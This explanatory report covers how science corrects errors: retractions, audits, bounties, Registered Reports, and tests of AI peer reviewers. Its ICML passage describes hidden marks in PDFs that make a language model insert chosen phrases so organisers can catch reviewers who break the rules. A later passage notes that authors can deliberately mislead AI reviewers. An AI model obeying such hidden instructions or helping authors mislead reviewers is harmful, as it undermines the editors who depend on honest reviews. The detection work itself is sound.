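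A referee could have seen from the manuscript that a study of 12 children with no comparison group could not show that the vaccine caused autism, but could not have learned from it how the children had come to be in the study. In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer reported in *The Sunday Times* that Wakefield had been paid to work for lawyers preparing to sue vaccine manufacturers, and that some of the children were involved in the litigation.

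Ten of the 13 authors, not including Wakefield, withdrew the paper's interpretation in March 2004, but the rest of the paper stood. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, began hearings in 2007. In January 2010 it found that Wakefield had been dishonest about how the children were selected and had subjected some of them to invasive tests without proper ethical approval. *The Lancet* retracted the whole paper within days, 12 years after publishing it. By then, large studies had found no link between the vaccine and autism.

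*Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* examined how later works cited Wakefield's paper. Between 2005 and 2010, 38% of the works that cited it noted the partial retraction. Between 2011 and 2018, 72% noted either the partial or the full retraction, and in 2018 alone, 54 of 61 (89%) did. These rates are much higher than the 5.4% that Hsiao and Schneider found for retracted papers in general, probably because so many people had heard of the case. The full retraction may also have raised the rate, but the publicity came at about the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

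### Attempts to correct papers faster

PubPeer lets critics publish objections to a paper without the journal's permission. They can comment anonymously, which protects junior researchers who suspect a powerful colleague. But someone who reads only the journal's version may never see the comments. In Lesné's case, more than two years passed between the first comments on his work and the retraction of his best-known paper. It is also hard to measure how much PubPeer speeds up retractions. People tend to comment on papers that already look suspicious, so a higher retraction rate among those papers would not prove that the comments caused it.

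Other efforts aim to make retractions more visible. In June 2024 NISO, an American standards organisation, published recommendations on how to communicate retractions and expressions of concern, as Science Editor reports. They cover how publishers should announce a decision, but leave the decision itself to editors. Some reference managers, the programs researchers use to store papers and format citations, now warn users about retracted papers in their libraries. Such alerts could have helped with at most 38% of the reviews that Xu and colleagues studied, since the rest came out before any of the trials they included had been retracted.

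A few journals publish referees' reports, so a reader who finds a flaw can see whether a referee raised it and how the authors replied. Hopewell and colleagues used such reports to identify what referees had missed in real trials. There is less reason to expect openness to make referees more careful. In the planted-error trial by Godlee and colleagues, referees who had to sign their reports found no more errors than the others, although signing a report for the authors differs from publishing it.

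The most direct proposal is to set deadlines. The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions*, which summarises a 2026 report by the American science academies, suggests that editors assess a concern within four weeks. They should have published at least an interim notice or be deciding what to do by 12 weeks, and have resolved most cases by 25 weeks. The report also recommends judging whether a paper is reliable separately from who is to blame. An editor could then retract a paper without waiting for an employer or regulator to decide whether anyone had been dishonest, which might have shortened the Wakefield case by years.

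Journals are a long way from meeting these deadlines. Xu and colleagues cite an estimated median of 22.1 months, or about 96 weeks, between a complaint about a trial and the journal's first correction. The bioethicist Lisa Rasmussen considers the targets reasonable under the best conditions but warns that editors already have too much to do, according to UA.News. But a hasty retraction can do harm and authors deserve a fair process, as Barbara Jasny, then deputy editor of *Science*, advised other editors, according to Science Editor. An early expression of concern is a good compromise, because it warns readers while the authors still have a chance to answer.

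### How far science corrects itself

People who call science self-correcting often mean that specialists eventually stop believing false results. This happened in several famous cases, including Schön's and Wakefield's, but we can't infer much from them about dull papers that nobody builds on.

The claim is much weaker when applied to the published record. Journals leave many known problems uncorrected for years, and most authors who cite a retracted paper do not mention the retraction. Even perfect labels and alerts would come too late to prevent much of the damage. On average, the papers that Hsiao and Schneider studied had 12.9 citations before the year of retraction, 2.7 during it and 6.2 afterwards, so about 59% of the citations came before the year of retraction. Faster retraction would prevent some of those.

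## Using language models as reviewers

If reviewers caught more flaws before publication, journals would have less to correct afterwards. But there are not enough careful reviewers for the growing number of papers. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). Conferences and individual reviewers have therefore started using language-model reviewers, which are AI systems that read a paper and write a review or a list of errors. They work quickly and often cost less than a dollar per paper.

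### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI-26, an AI conference that reviewed its papers between August and November 2025, was the first to try AI reviewing on a large scale. All 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe the system they built for the conference. It used OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced.

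The system gave GPT-5 each paper both as a PDF and as converted text, because the model misread some equations and tables when it had only the PDF. GPT-5 then worked through five stages, each with its own instructions and the results of the earlier stages. After that, it drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. The review gave no score or recommendation. A second model checked for problems such as offensive language, and people inspected what it flagged. The whole batch took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI paid.

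To test the system, Biswas and colleagues had a language model plant 783 errors in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, one error per copy. The last two columns of the table show how many errors of each kind GPT-5 reported when it had a single prompt and when it ran the full system.

| Stage | What the model examines | Tool | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
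| Story | Whether the evidence supports the main claim | None | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | Clarity and organisation | None | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | Comparisons, datasets and statistics | Running code | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | Equations, proofs, algorithms and tables | Running code | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | Novelty compared with published work | Web search | 26% | 45% |
| All errors | | | 43% | 64% |

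The system sometimes found an error and then left it out of the review. The significance stage caught 53% of the significance errors, but the final reviews included only 45%.

### What authors and reviewers thought of it

Biswas and colleagues invited everyone involved to rate both the human and AI reviews, and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points the respondent had not considered. They scored 0.38 points worse for dwelling on minor issues and 0.22 worse for making technical errors of their own. In written comments, respondents most often complained that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty and importance.

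Of the reviewers and chairs who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the review had changed their view of the paper.

Responding was voluntary, and authors sent in just 575 responses about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers. People with strong feelings about AI, whether positive or negative, were probably more likely to respond.

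Another weakness in the comparison between human and AI reviews is that the overall averages do not adjust for who responded. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rate all reviews more harshly than committee members do, human reviews will look worse partly because a larger share of their ratings came from authors. Authors also favored AI reviews by a wider margin than committee members did, so the overall figures do not represent either group's opinion well.

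### How many planted errors current models find

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Between March and June 2026, he ran the papers through models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and through two commercial review services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. All three model developers have since announced newer models. The table gives some of the results.

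| System | Errors found | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | About $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | Subscription |

Systems that made more comments generally found more errors, so ranking them by detection rate favours systems that comment more. GPT-5.5 made about seven comments for every planted error it found, and Reviewer3 made about four. The other comments may have been false alarms or may have pointed to real faults in the original papers. Litvak did not check which, so his test does not measure false positives.

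Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Their absence might lead a careful referee to suspect that the authors had picked their best result, but none of the systems raised the issue. Omissions may be hard for a model to detect because they leave no faulty sentence to flag.

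In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed test by planting 357 errors in copies of 15 astrophysics preprints from April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from July. They made three copies of each paper, nearly all with four errors: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in the description of a cited source, and one of a more general kind, such as a contradiction between the methods and the results. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle mathematical error might be a wrong sign on a minor term, and a blatant one might be an equation whose units made no sense.

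The researchers compared twelve systems, including their own, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies. Skepthical uses algebra software to check mathematics and code to check numbers, and it compares claims about other papers with the papers themselves. The table compares Skepthical with GPT-5.5, which was given a long list of instructions.

| Type of error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, machine learning |
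|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited sources | 18% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 74% | 91% | 78% |
| General | 73% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| All errors | 61% | 71% | 81% | 77% |

The AI reviewers were weakest at catching misreported sources, particularly in astrophysics. Skepthical did better there because it had to fetch each cited paper. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could also download papers, but the logs show that it never did in its astrophysics runs. In machine learning, fetching the papers made little difference, probably because the models had already learned much of that literature in training. A researcher in a small field should therefore be wary when an AI reviewer finds no fault with a paper's citations without having opened the sources.

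Results depended heavily on the model and the instructions. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's figure to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's. Two small models that other researchers had trained for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field. Severity mattered less than one might expect for the best systems, which caught 57–73% of the subtle errors.

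*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure for papers from eight subjects. The best combination, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAIReview, found 71.6% of the planted errors, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 with a single prompt. OpenAIReview is an open-source program that goes through a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. The combination did best on flawed experiments (85%) and false claims (83%), and worst on small changes to the mathematics (47%). But when Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of the planted errors by hand, only 33 were clearly errors, so a perfect reviewer might not have scored 100%.

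Older models did much worse on an earlier test. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted 713 errors in copies of machine-learning papers, with each error undermining a key claim. They asked five models to list the passages most likely to contain a serious error. GPT-5 did best, but its top ten guesses included the right passage for only 39.1% of the errors, and its top three for 19.2%. Newer models have replaced all five. Models have probably improved since then, but the tests used different errors and scoring rules, so the difference between 39% and 72% does not measure by how much.

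### Pooling several models

Several models together find more errors than any one of them. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together found 91 errors, and adding the two commercial services raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so using different models seems more worthwhile than repeating one.

Nguyen and colleagues pooled six models in OpenAIReview and found 83.3% of the errors, about 12 percentage points more than GPT-5.5 found alone. Individually, the six models found between 33% and 72%. Together they would have found about 99% if their misses had been unrelated, but like human referees, the models tend to miss the same hard errors.

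Pooling also gives people more to read. The eleven systems in Litvak's full ranking made about 3,600 comments on ten short sets of planted errors, or roughly 360 per paper before anyone removed duplicates. GPT-5.5 alone made about 51 comments per paper. If an editor spent five minutes checking each of those, one paper would take more than four hours, and the editor's time would cost far more than the 30 cents for running the model.

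### How often the comments are wrong

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran every system on copies of the papers without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were wrong, a different measure from the false-positive rate defined earlier. For GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, 3.4% of the flags on the astrophysics papers and 13% (9 of 69) on the machine-learning papers were wrong.

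These figures probably understate the rate of false flags in ordinary use. A language model discarded tentative points and matters of interpretation before the flags were checked, and disputed flags did not count as false. The rates also varied greatly by subject. Of the flags about mathematics, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Yet a mathematical objection may look especially authoritative to an editor who can't check it.

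Users of a public version of OpenAIReview, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, gave 407 comments a positive vote and 283 a negative one. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to sort the negative votes by likely reason. It attributed 109 to false alarms, 49 to trivial complaints and 43 to unreasonable demands for detail. But users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so the votes don't show how many comments were wrong overall.

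### Comparison with human referees

Referees in the *BMJ* trial found about 30% of the major errors in a paper, while GPT-5.5 found 71% of the errors in Litvak's test. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the two tests used different papers and different errors. Litvak had replaced his first set of errors with harder ones because the models found nearly all of them easily. If he had made the errors harder still, the models might have done worse than the referees.

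The instructions also differed. The *BMJ* referees wrote ordinary reviews, whereas many of the AI systems were told to list every error. People too do much better with specific instructions, as the novices with a checklist did.

Models often find far fewer errors when they write an ordinary review. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several systems on 115 papers with one planted error each, and counted an error as found only if the review listed it as a weakness. The best system found 27%. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested two older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 145 errors. The models found 12.1% in an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's claims. The AAAI system also wrote full reviews and found 64%, but it used a stronger model and several rounds of checking.

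Language models also planted many of the errors, and may be unusually good at noticing the kinds of error that language models invent. A reviewer could spot some of these errors without understanding the science, because they fit poorly with the surrounding sentences. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) created 1,164 contradictions for *Beyond Imitation* and asked people to read a sample of 50. The readers thought that 34% of these did not fit smoothly with the surrounding text.

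No published trial appears to have tested current models and human referees on the same planted errors under the same conditions. Kim and colleagues cite the nearest equivalent, an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw, while GPT-4, which is much older than current models, could identify certain flaws. A proper comparison would give both groups the same instructions and the same limit on comments, since a referee who writes eight comments has fewer chances to find a planted error than a model that writes fifty.

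There is better evidence that people and models notice different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared official reviews of 70 papers with the comments of three AI systems. On average, about 7 passages per paper drew comments from both humans and AI systems, 9 from humans only, and 15 from AI systems only. Humans wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about matters such as novelty, while the AI systems concentrated on technical details. This fits what people said about the AAAI reviews, and suggests that replacing a human referee with a model would lose some of what humans notice, even if the model found more errors.

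### Errors in published papers

AI reviewers can also examine papers that have already passed review. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or miscalculated tables, in 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues. One run listed possible mistakes and a second tried to remove the false alarms. The system flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, and an average of 4.7 per paper.

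The researchers then checked all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They judged 86 of those, about a quarter of all the flags, to be potentially substantive, meaning that they might affect a result or mislead a typical reader. The share would probably be lower for a random set of papers, because the system had already flagged something substantive in each of these 60.

The people who confirmed the flags had also built the system, and they saw its explanation before deciding. Independent specialists might have confirmed fewer. The success rate was also high partly because small mistakes are so common. In a search for rare flaws, such as fabricated data, a far larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

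In a separate test, the system found 60% of 90 planted errors. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes (4.7 × 0.832 / 0.60). This is a rough estimate, since planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. But it shows that a published paper with a few confirmed mistakes is ordinary, and that an editor needs to know how serious the mistakes are before acting.

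### How reviewers use language models

A conference can use AI to improve human reviews without letting it write any. At ICLR in 2025, Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews in which an AI system gave some reviewers feedback on what they had written. Kim and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and blinded evaluators found them more informative. These results don't establish that the reviewers caught more errors.

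Many reviewers use language models on their own initiative, so conferences have had to make rules. In 2026, ICML adopted two policies. The conservative policy banned reviewers from using language models. The permissive one let them use the models to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper, suggest criticisms or write the review. Authors could require the conservative policy, and did so for 29% of papers. Reviewers stated which policy they preferred, and nobody who preferred the permissive policy had to follow the conservative one.

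The chairs also tested whether reviewers obeyed the ban. They marked the PDFs so that a language model processing one would usually include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chairs caught 506 people this way, who had written 795 reviews. ICML rejected 497 papers as a punishment. Kim and colleagues trace these rejections to 398 of the reviewers, whom the conference had required to review because they had submitted papers.

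This method rarely flags an innocent person, but it is easy to evade and mainly catches people who paste a model's output straight into their review. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy admitted using a language model, even though the survey excluded those already caught. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use. Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. It classified only about half of the reviews of papers under the conservative policy as fully human-written. This result may overstate the cheating, because such programs often classify human reviews polished by AI as AI-written.

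ICML randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to either a conservative or a permissive policy on language model use to test whether the policy made a difference. Among papers whose authors were willing to have either policy, the conference accepted 27.0% under the conservative policy and 26.5% under the permissive one. Scores were almost identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher in one comparison and no differently in the other.

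The trial measured the effect of AI policies that many reviewers ignored, so it can't rule out an effect of AI use itself on scores. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the conservative policy and 35.4% under the permissive one, a difference of only 13 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the policy's effect on scores ran from −0.07 to 0.07 on a six-point scale. If the policy changed scores only by changing AI use in 13% of reviews, AI use could have moved the scores of those reviews by about half a point in either direction. The survey suggests a much bigger difference in use, 91.5% against 22.5%, which would reduce the possible effect to about a tenth of a point. We can't tell which limit is closer to the truth without knowing who used AI.

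### Should AI systems write official reviews?

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that today's AI systems should not review papers. It points out that acceptance at a leading conference can change someone's career, and compares automated reviewing with earlier automated decision systems that turned out to be discriminatory. On this view, conferences should have evidence that AI reviews are reliable before they use them, and the AAAI pilot was wrong to use them first.

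People who favour AI reviews reply that the existing system is already failing. Nguyen and colleagues cite a model by Liu and Tan in which overworked reviewers make more random decisions, authors respond by submitting weak papers that might be accepted by chance, and the extra submissions overwork the reviewers further. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that AI help is necessary, because only reviews that separate good papers from bad ones more accurately can stop this cycle.

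That conclusion depends on whether AI systems can tell good papers from bad ones. Nguyen and colleagues found some evidence that they can. When given pairs of one highly regarded paper and one poorly regarded paper, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made more comments on the weaker paper 83% of the time. But conferences need most help with papers between those extremes. The older models Alharbi tested failed to distinguish even the easy cases, giving papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected about the same average score, at least 7 out of 10, as papers they had clearly accepted.

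The objection to AI reviews is weaker when they add to human reviews and give no score, as at AAAI. A wrong comment then wastes someone's time but affects the decision only if a chair believes it. Using one model for every paper is still risky, because its blind spots will affect all of them in the same way, whereas human referees differ. Some AAAI respondents worried that authors would start writing to please the AI. Authors can also deliberately mislead AI reviewers, as Teo and colleagues confirmed in their own tests.

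NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 that comes closer to the evaluation the critics want. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without AI, with a language model they can use freely, or with one that gives more structured guidance. The conference records what reviewers ask the model, and area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which were AI-assisted. This should show much more about how reviewers use AI than ICML's trial could. But area chairs may prefer a longer or more polished review even if it catches no more errors, so planting known errors in some papers would make the experiment more informative.

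## Choosing and combining checks

An AI reviewer can read a paper for less than a dollar, while a replication may take months. An editor, funder or laboratory head with a fixed budget therefore has to decide which papers get which checks. The table compares the main checks on a finished paper. The costs are rough estimates, and several come from a single project.

| Check | What it needs | Rough cost per paper | What it can reveal |
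|---|---|---|---|
| Software for numbers and images | Paper only | Seconds to run, minutes to look at each flag | Impossible or inconsistent numbers, duplicated images |
| Reporting checklist | Paper and study registration | 15 to 30 minutes | Missing details, switched outcomes |
| AI reviewer | Paper only | Often under $1, plus up to several hours to check its comments | Mistakes in mathematics, numbers and reasoning |
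| Referees | Usually the paper only | Hours of unpaid work by two or three specialists | Poor design, overstated conclusions |
| Forecasts of replication | Paper only | A short assessment by each of several people | Claims with weak evidence behind them |
| Inspecting the raw data | Data | Hours, if the authors supply usable files | Copied rows and other signs of fabrication |
| Re-running and varying the analysis | Data and code | Days or weeks | Coding errors, results that depend on one choice of analysis |
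| Full audit | Data, code and laboratory records | About $900 to $9,000 | Fabrication, careless methods |
| Replication | New data | Months, often with hundreds of participants | Chance findings, exaggerated effects |

Most of the quick checks use only the paper, so they cannot expose an invented dataset that somebody has analysed properly. Getting the data is often harder than examining them, and success depends on who asks and when. An editor can ask before acceptance, when authors have most reason to comply. A funder can make sharing a condition of the grant. A laboratory head already has the files and can ask a colleague to re-run each analysis before submission. In The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, the psychologist Russell Poldrack said that his department at Stanford has a consultant who does this for its members.

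### A screen and an audit of the same 1,000 papers

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 papers contain fabricated data, and that a screening program flags 60% of the fabricated papers and 5% of the sound ones. It flags 61 papers, of which 12 are fabricated and 49 are sound. About four in five flags are therefore false, and the program misses the other eight fabricated papers.

The screen is still useful if people treat a flag as a reason to look further. If a full audit always recognises fabrication, auditing the 61 flagged papers will expose 12 of the 20 fabricated papers. Auditing 50 papers chosen at random will expose one on average, with a 35% chance of exposing none. Auditing flagged papers therefore finds about ten times as many fabrications per audit. But an editor who rejected all 61 without an audit would punish 49 honest teams.

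A random audit is much better for estimating the base rate. In principle, the editor could also work it out from the number of flags:

*b* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*d* − *f*) = (0.061 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 2%

But if the false-positive rate *f* is really 6%, the same 61 flags imply a base rate of only 0.2%. Few users of a screen know its false-positive rate that precisely. A random audit doesn't depend on that rate, but 50 papers is a small sample, so finding one fabrication is compatible with a base rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 10%.

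The auditors should not choose the papers themselves. Brodeur et al. (2026) point out that teams who pick papers they doubt could make research look less reliable than it is. In the Institute for Replication's project on economics and political science, only 13.6% of the teams were assigned their paper.

Random audits may also deter fraud, because nobody can avoid one by making a paper look ordinary. If every paper had a 5% chance of being audited, someone who published 55 fraudulent papers, as Diederik Stapel did, would have a 94% chance of at least one audit (1 − 0.95⁵⁵).

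### When a second check helps

A second screen might catch the eight fabricated papers that passed the first, depending on whether the two screens miss the same papers. The table gives the average results for two screens that are each as accurate as the one above.

| Screens | Fabricated papers flagged | Sound papers flagged | Flags that are right | Fabricated papers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
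| One screen | 12 | 49 | 20% | 8 |
| Two that always agree | 12 | 49 | 20% | 8 |
| Two independent screens, counting a flag from either | 16.8 | 95.6 | 15% | 3.2 |
| Two independent screens, counting only papers both flag | 7.2 | 2.5 | 75% | 12.8 |

An editor should ask authors for their data if either screen flags their paper, because the request does little harm to an honest author. Before accusing anyone, the editor should have more evidence than flags from both screens, since a quarter of the papers flagged by both are sound.

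Real checks are seldom independent. Numbers calculated from an invented spreadsheet will usually pass both statcheck and GRIM. An editor who already uses them would gain more from asking for the spreadsheet than from adding another test of the printed numbers. Before paying for a second check, a buyer should ask how many flaws it finds that the existing check misses. One way to measure this is to run both on the same papers with planted errors.

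### Auditing laboratories at random

Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, simulated 100 competing laboratories to see how many audits would be needed to keep standards up. Each laboratory makes some level of effort *e*, from 1 to 100, and its chance of declaring a false hypothesis true is

*α* = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

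where *W* is its power, set at 0.8. An effort of 75 gives the usual 5% false-positive rate, and an effort of 1 gives 67%. Laboratories that make less effort publish more, and productive laboratories are more likely to produce "child" laboratories that copy their habits. Without audits, effort collapsed to the minimum in 99.8% of the simulations. Auditing 1.35% of papers prevented the collapse in 71% of simulations, and auditing 1.94% prevented it in 95%.

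These results depend on Barnett and colleagues' assumption that audited laboratories, their parents and their children would all try harder after an audit. When they removed that assumption, audits prevented the collapse in only 0.4% of simulations, even though the auditors still closed the worst laboratories. Audits worked better when they closed no laboratories. The simulation therefore shows that audits could work if they change behaviour, but gives no evidence that they would change it.

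It also assumes that research starts out in good condition. When the starting effort was 50, which means a false-positive rate of about 7% instead of 5%, the lower audit rate never prevented the collapse. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that real research may already be in that position and need far more audits.

They estimate that auditing 1.94% of papers would cost $169 per published paper, or $15.9 million a year for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. This seems ten times too high for their stated assumptions. They assume that one auditor, paid $105,000 a year, audits ten papers a month, which comes to about $875 per audited paper. But $15.9 million for 1,824 audited papers is about $8,700 each, roughly a month's salary. At $875 per paper, the total would be about $1.6 million. Setting up and running the system would add to either figure.

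Audits of this kind have precedents. According to the management adviser Glick, the US Food and Drug Administration began auditing the data of clinical research laboratories in 1977. Science Foundation Ireland, a public funder, later introduced random audits of the laboratory scientists it supports. Barnett and colleagues recommend a pilot with five to ten laboratories, which would at least show what an audit costs and how people react to one.

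### Paying people to find errors

Software companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws. The psychologist Malte Elson and his colleagues brought the idea to research in February 2024 with ERROR, a project based at the University of Bern. It pays reviewers to check the data, code, statistics and citations of influential psychology papers. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that a reviewer earns up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs depending on how serious the errors are. Authors receive 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

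ERROR has a budget of 250,000 francs to review 100 papers over four years, but progress has been slow. It needs authors' consent, partly because only they can supply the data, and by August 2024 just 17 authors had agreed out of 134 selected papers. In a July 2025 blog post, *The ERROR project*, Elson wrote that the team had published four reviews. One found that a 2018 paper on racial bias and police use of lethal force had a major error affecting a core conclusion. The paper's authors took the finding well, and ERROR recommended that they seek a correction.

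Finding a major error in one of four papers is weak evidence of how common such errors are. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1% to 81%, and authors who agree to an inspection may be more careful than those who don't.

The first review also shows how two checks can miss the same error. Poldrack examined a paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel that included a survey of earlier studies, checked a tenth of those studies and found minor mistakes. Wessel then had his trainees re-check all of them, and they found more mistakes but also made new ones. Wessel calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had made the same error somewhere without catching it.

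Bounties could encourage people to submit trivial or false reports. Software companies already find it expensive to review the reports they receive, and *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) describes a growing number of spam and AI-generated ones. ERROR limits this problem by choosing the papers and reviewers itself, as the University of Bern's *ERROR* explains. A bounty open to anyone with a language model would need a rule that discourages false alarms, such as a deposit that people lose if their report is wrong.

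In *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues want to find out, among other things, whether paying for error detection saves money overall. They plan to count the further grants that build on flawed work and the better ideas that nobody pursued because of it. If a review costs 2,500 francs and one paper in ten has a major error, finding each error costs 25,000 francs on average. That is well worth it if it prevents one misguided grant of 100,000 francs. But researchers often keep citing retracted papers without mentioning the retraction, so a funder shouldn't assume that finding an error will stop people from relying on the paper.

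### Data editors at journals

The American Economic Association has a more established system. It appointed the economist Lars Vilhuber as its first data editor in 2018. Under its *Data and Code Availability Policy*, his office checks whether authors' materials reproduce their results. Authors can't refuse this check as easily as they can refuse ERROR, because they want the journal to publish their paper.

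*Impacts of AEA data editing*, an undated summary by the AEA Data Editor, lists 2,791 manuscripts received and 4,470 reports written, about 1.6 per manuscript. The office handles around 400 articles a year. Undergraduates do almost all the checks after about 20 hours of training, which keeps the cost down. Even so, the association is likely to cut the budget, according to the summary.

Evidence that such rules work comes from political science. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, researchers used an AI-assisted system to re-run 384 studies from three leading journals. They fully reproduced 29.6% of the papers published before the journals adopted new rules on data access, and 79.8% of those published afterwards. Other things changed over the same period, and older code is harder to run, so the rules may not explain the whole increase. But when the researchers could get a replication package, they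 fully reproduced 94.4% of the papers (237 of 251). Most of the failures therefore came from missing materials, which a journal can require before publication.

A student's check can still miss a mistake in the code itself, so a journal with money left over could have an experienced analyst examine a random sample of its papers more closely.

### Screening trials before a review

Systematic reviewers can't rely on journals to remove suspect trials. ERROR (2025) summarised a *BMJ* article whose authors had notified journals in 2019 of serious concerns about 172 clinical trials. More than five years later, the journals had retracted only 22. Another 135 remained unretracted and had been cited 1,989 times in systematic reviews, guidelines and consensus statements.

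Reviewers can instead judge the trials themselves with a checklist such as INSPECT-SR, but this has a drawback too. If 18 of the 20 trials in a review are sound and the reviewers wrongly distrust 10% of sound trials, they will exclude about two good ones. To see whether such mistakes matter, they can calculate the result with and without the suspect trials. If the two results agree, any misjudgements matter little. If they differ, the reviewers can start by asking the suspect trials' authors for patient-level data.

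### Reviewing a study before it has results

All of these checks come after the researchers have done the work. In a Registered Report, the researchers submit their question, methods and analysis plan before collecting data, so referees can ask for changes while the researchers can still make them. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The journal then can't select for positive results, and the researchers have much less reason to look for them.

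In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports. Scheel and colleagues suggest that Registered Reports suffer less from selective publication, false positives or both.

One objection is that authors chose the format themselves, so the hypotheses in Registered Reports may have been less likely to be true in the first place. Researchers with a risky idea have more to gain from a guarantee of publication than those who expect a clear positive result. Replicators who doubt a finding may also prefer the format. *Registered Reports*, an early article in favour of it, promoted it partly as a way to encourage replications and the reporting of negative results.

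Self-selection could explain the low figure for Registered Reports, but it doesn't explain the high figure for ordinary studies. If ordinary studies have 80% power, at most 80% of them should give positive results, so at least 16 of the 52 percentage points between the two groups must have another cause, such as selective publication or flexible analysis. A journal could measure the format's effect more directly by finding authors willing to use either format and randomly choosing which of them get a Registered Report.

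The format does not stop an author from inventing the data, and a positive result can still be due to chance. Researchers also have to wait for the referees before they begin. For a funder, that delay is probably most worthwhile for expensive studies, where a design flaw found afterwards would waste the whole grant.

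## Judging research done by AI systems

Scientists developed the checks described so far to judge papers by human authors. AI systems can now run experiments and write whole papers themselves. People have judged this work by sending it to referees, showing it to experts on the same question, measuring its results and having computers check its proofs.

### A machine-written paper at a workshop

The AI Scientist generates a machine-learning idea, writes and runs the code, and writes the paper. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built the system with university researchers. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature*, that they sent three of the system's papers to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference, with the organisers' permission. The referees knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which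 ones.

One of the papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual threshold for acceptance, while the other two papers fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed beforehand. The organisers therefore never made a final decision, though they said they would very likely have accepted it.

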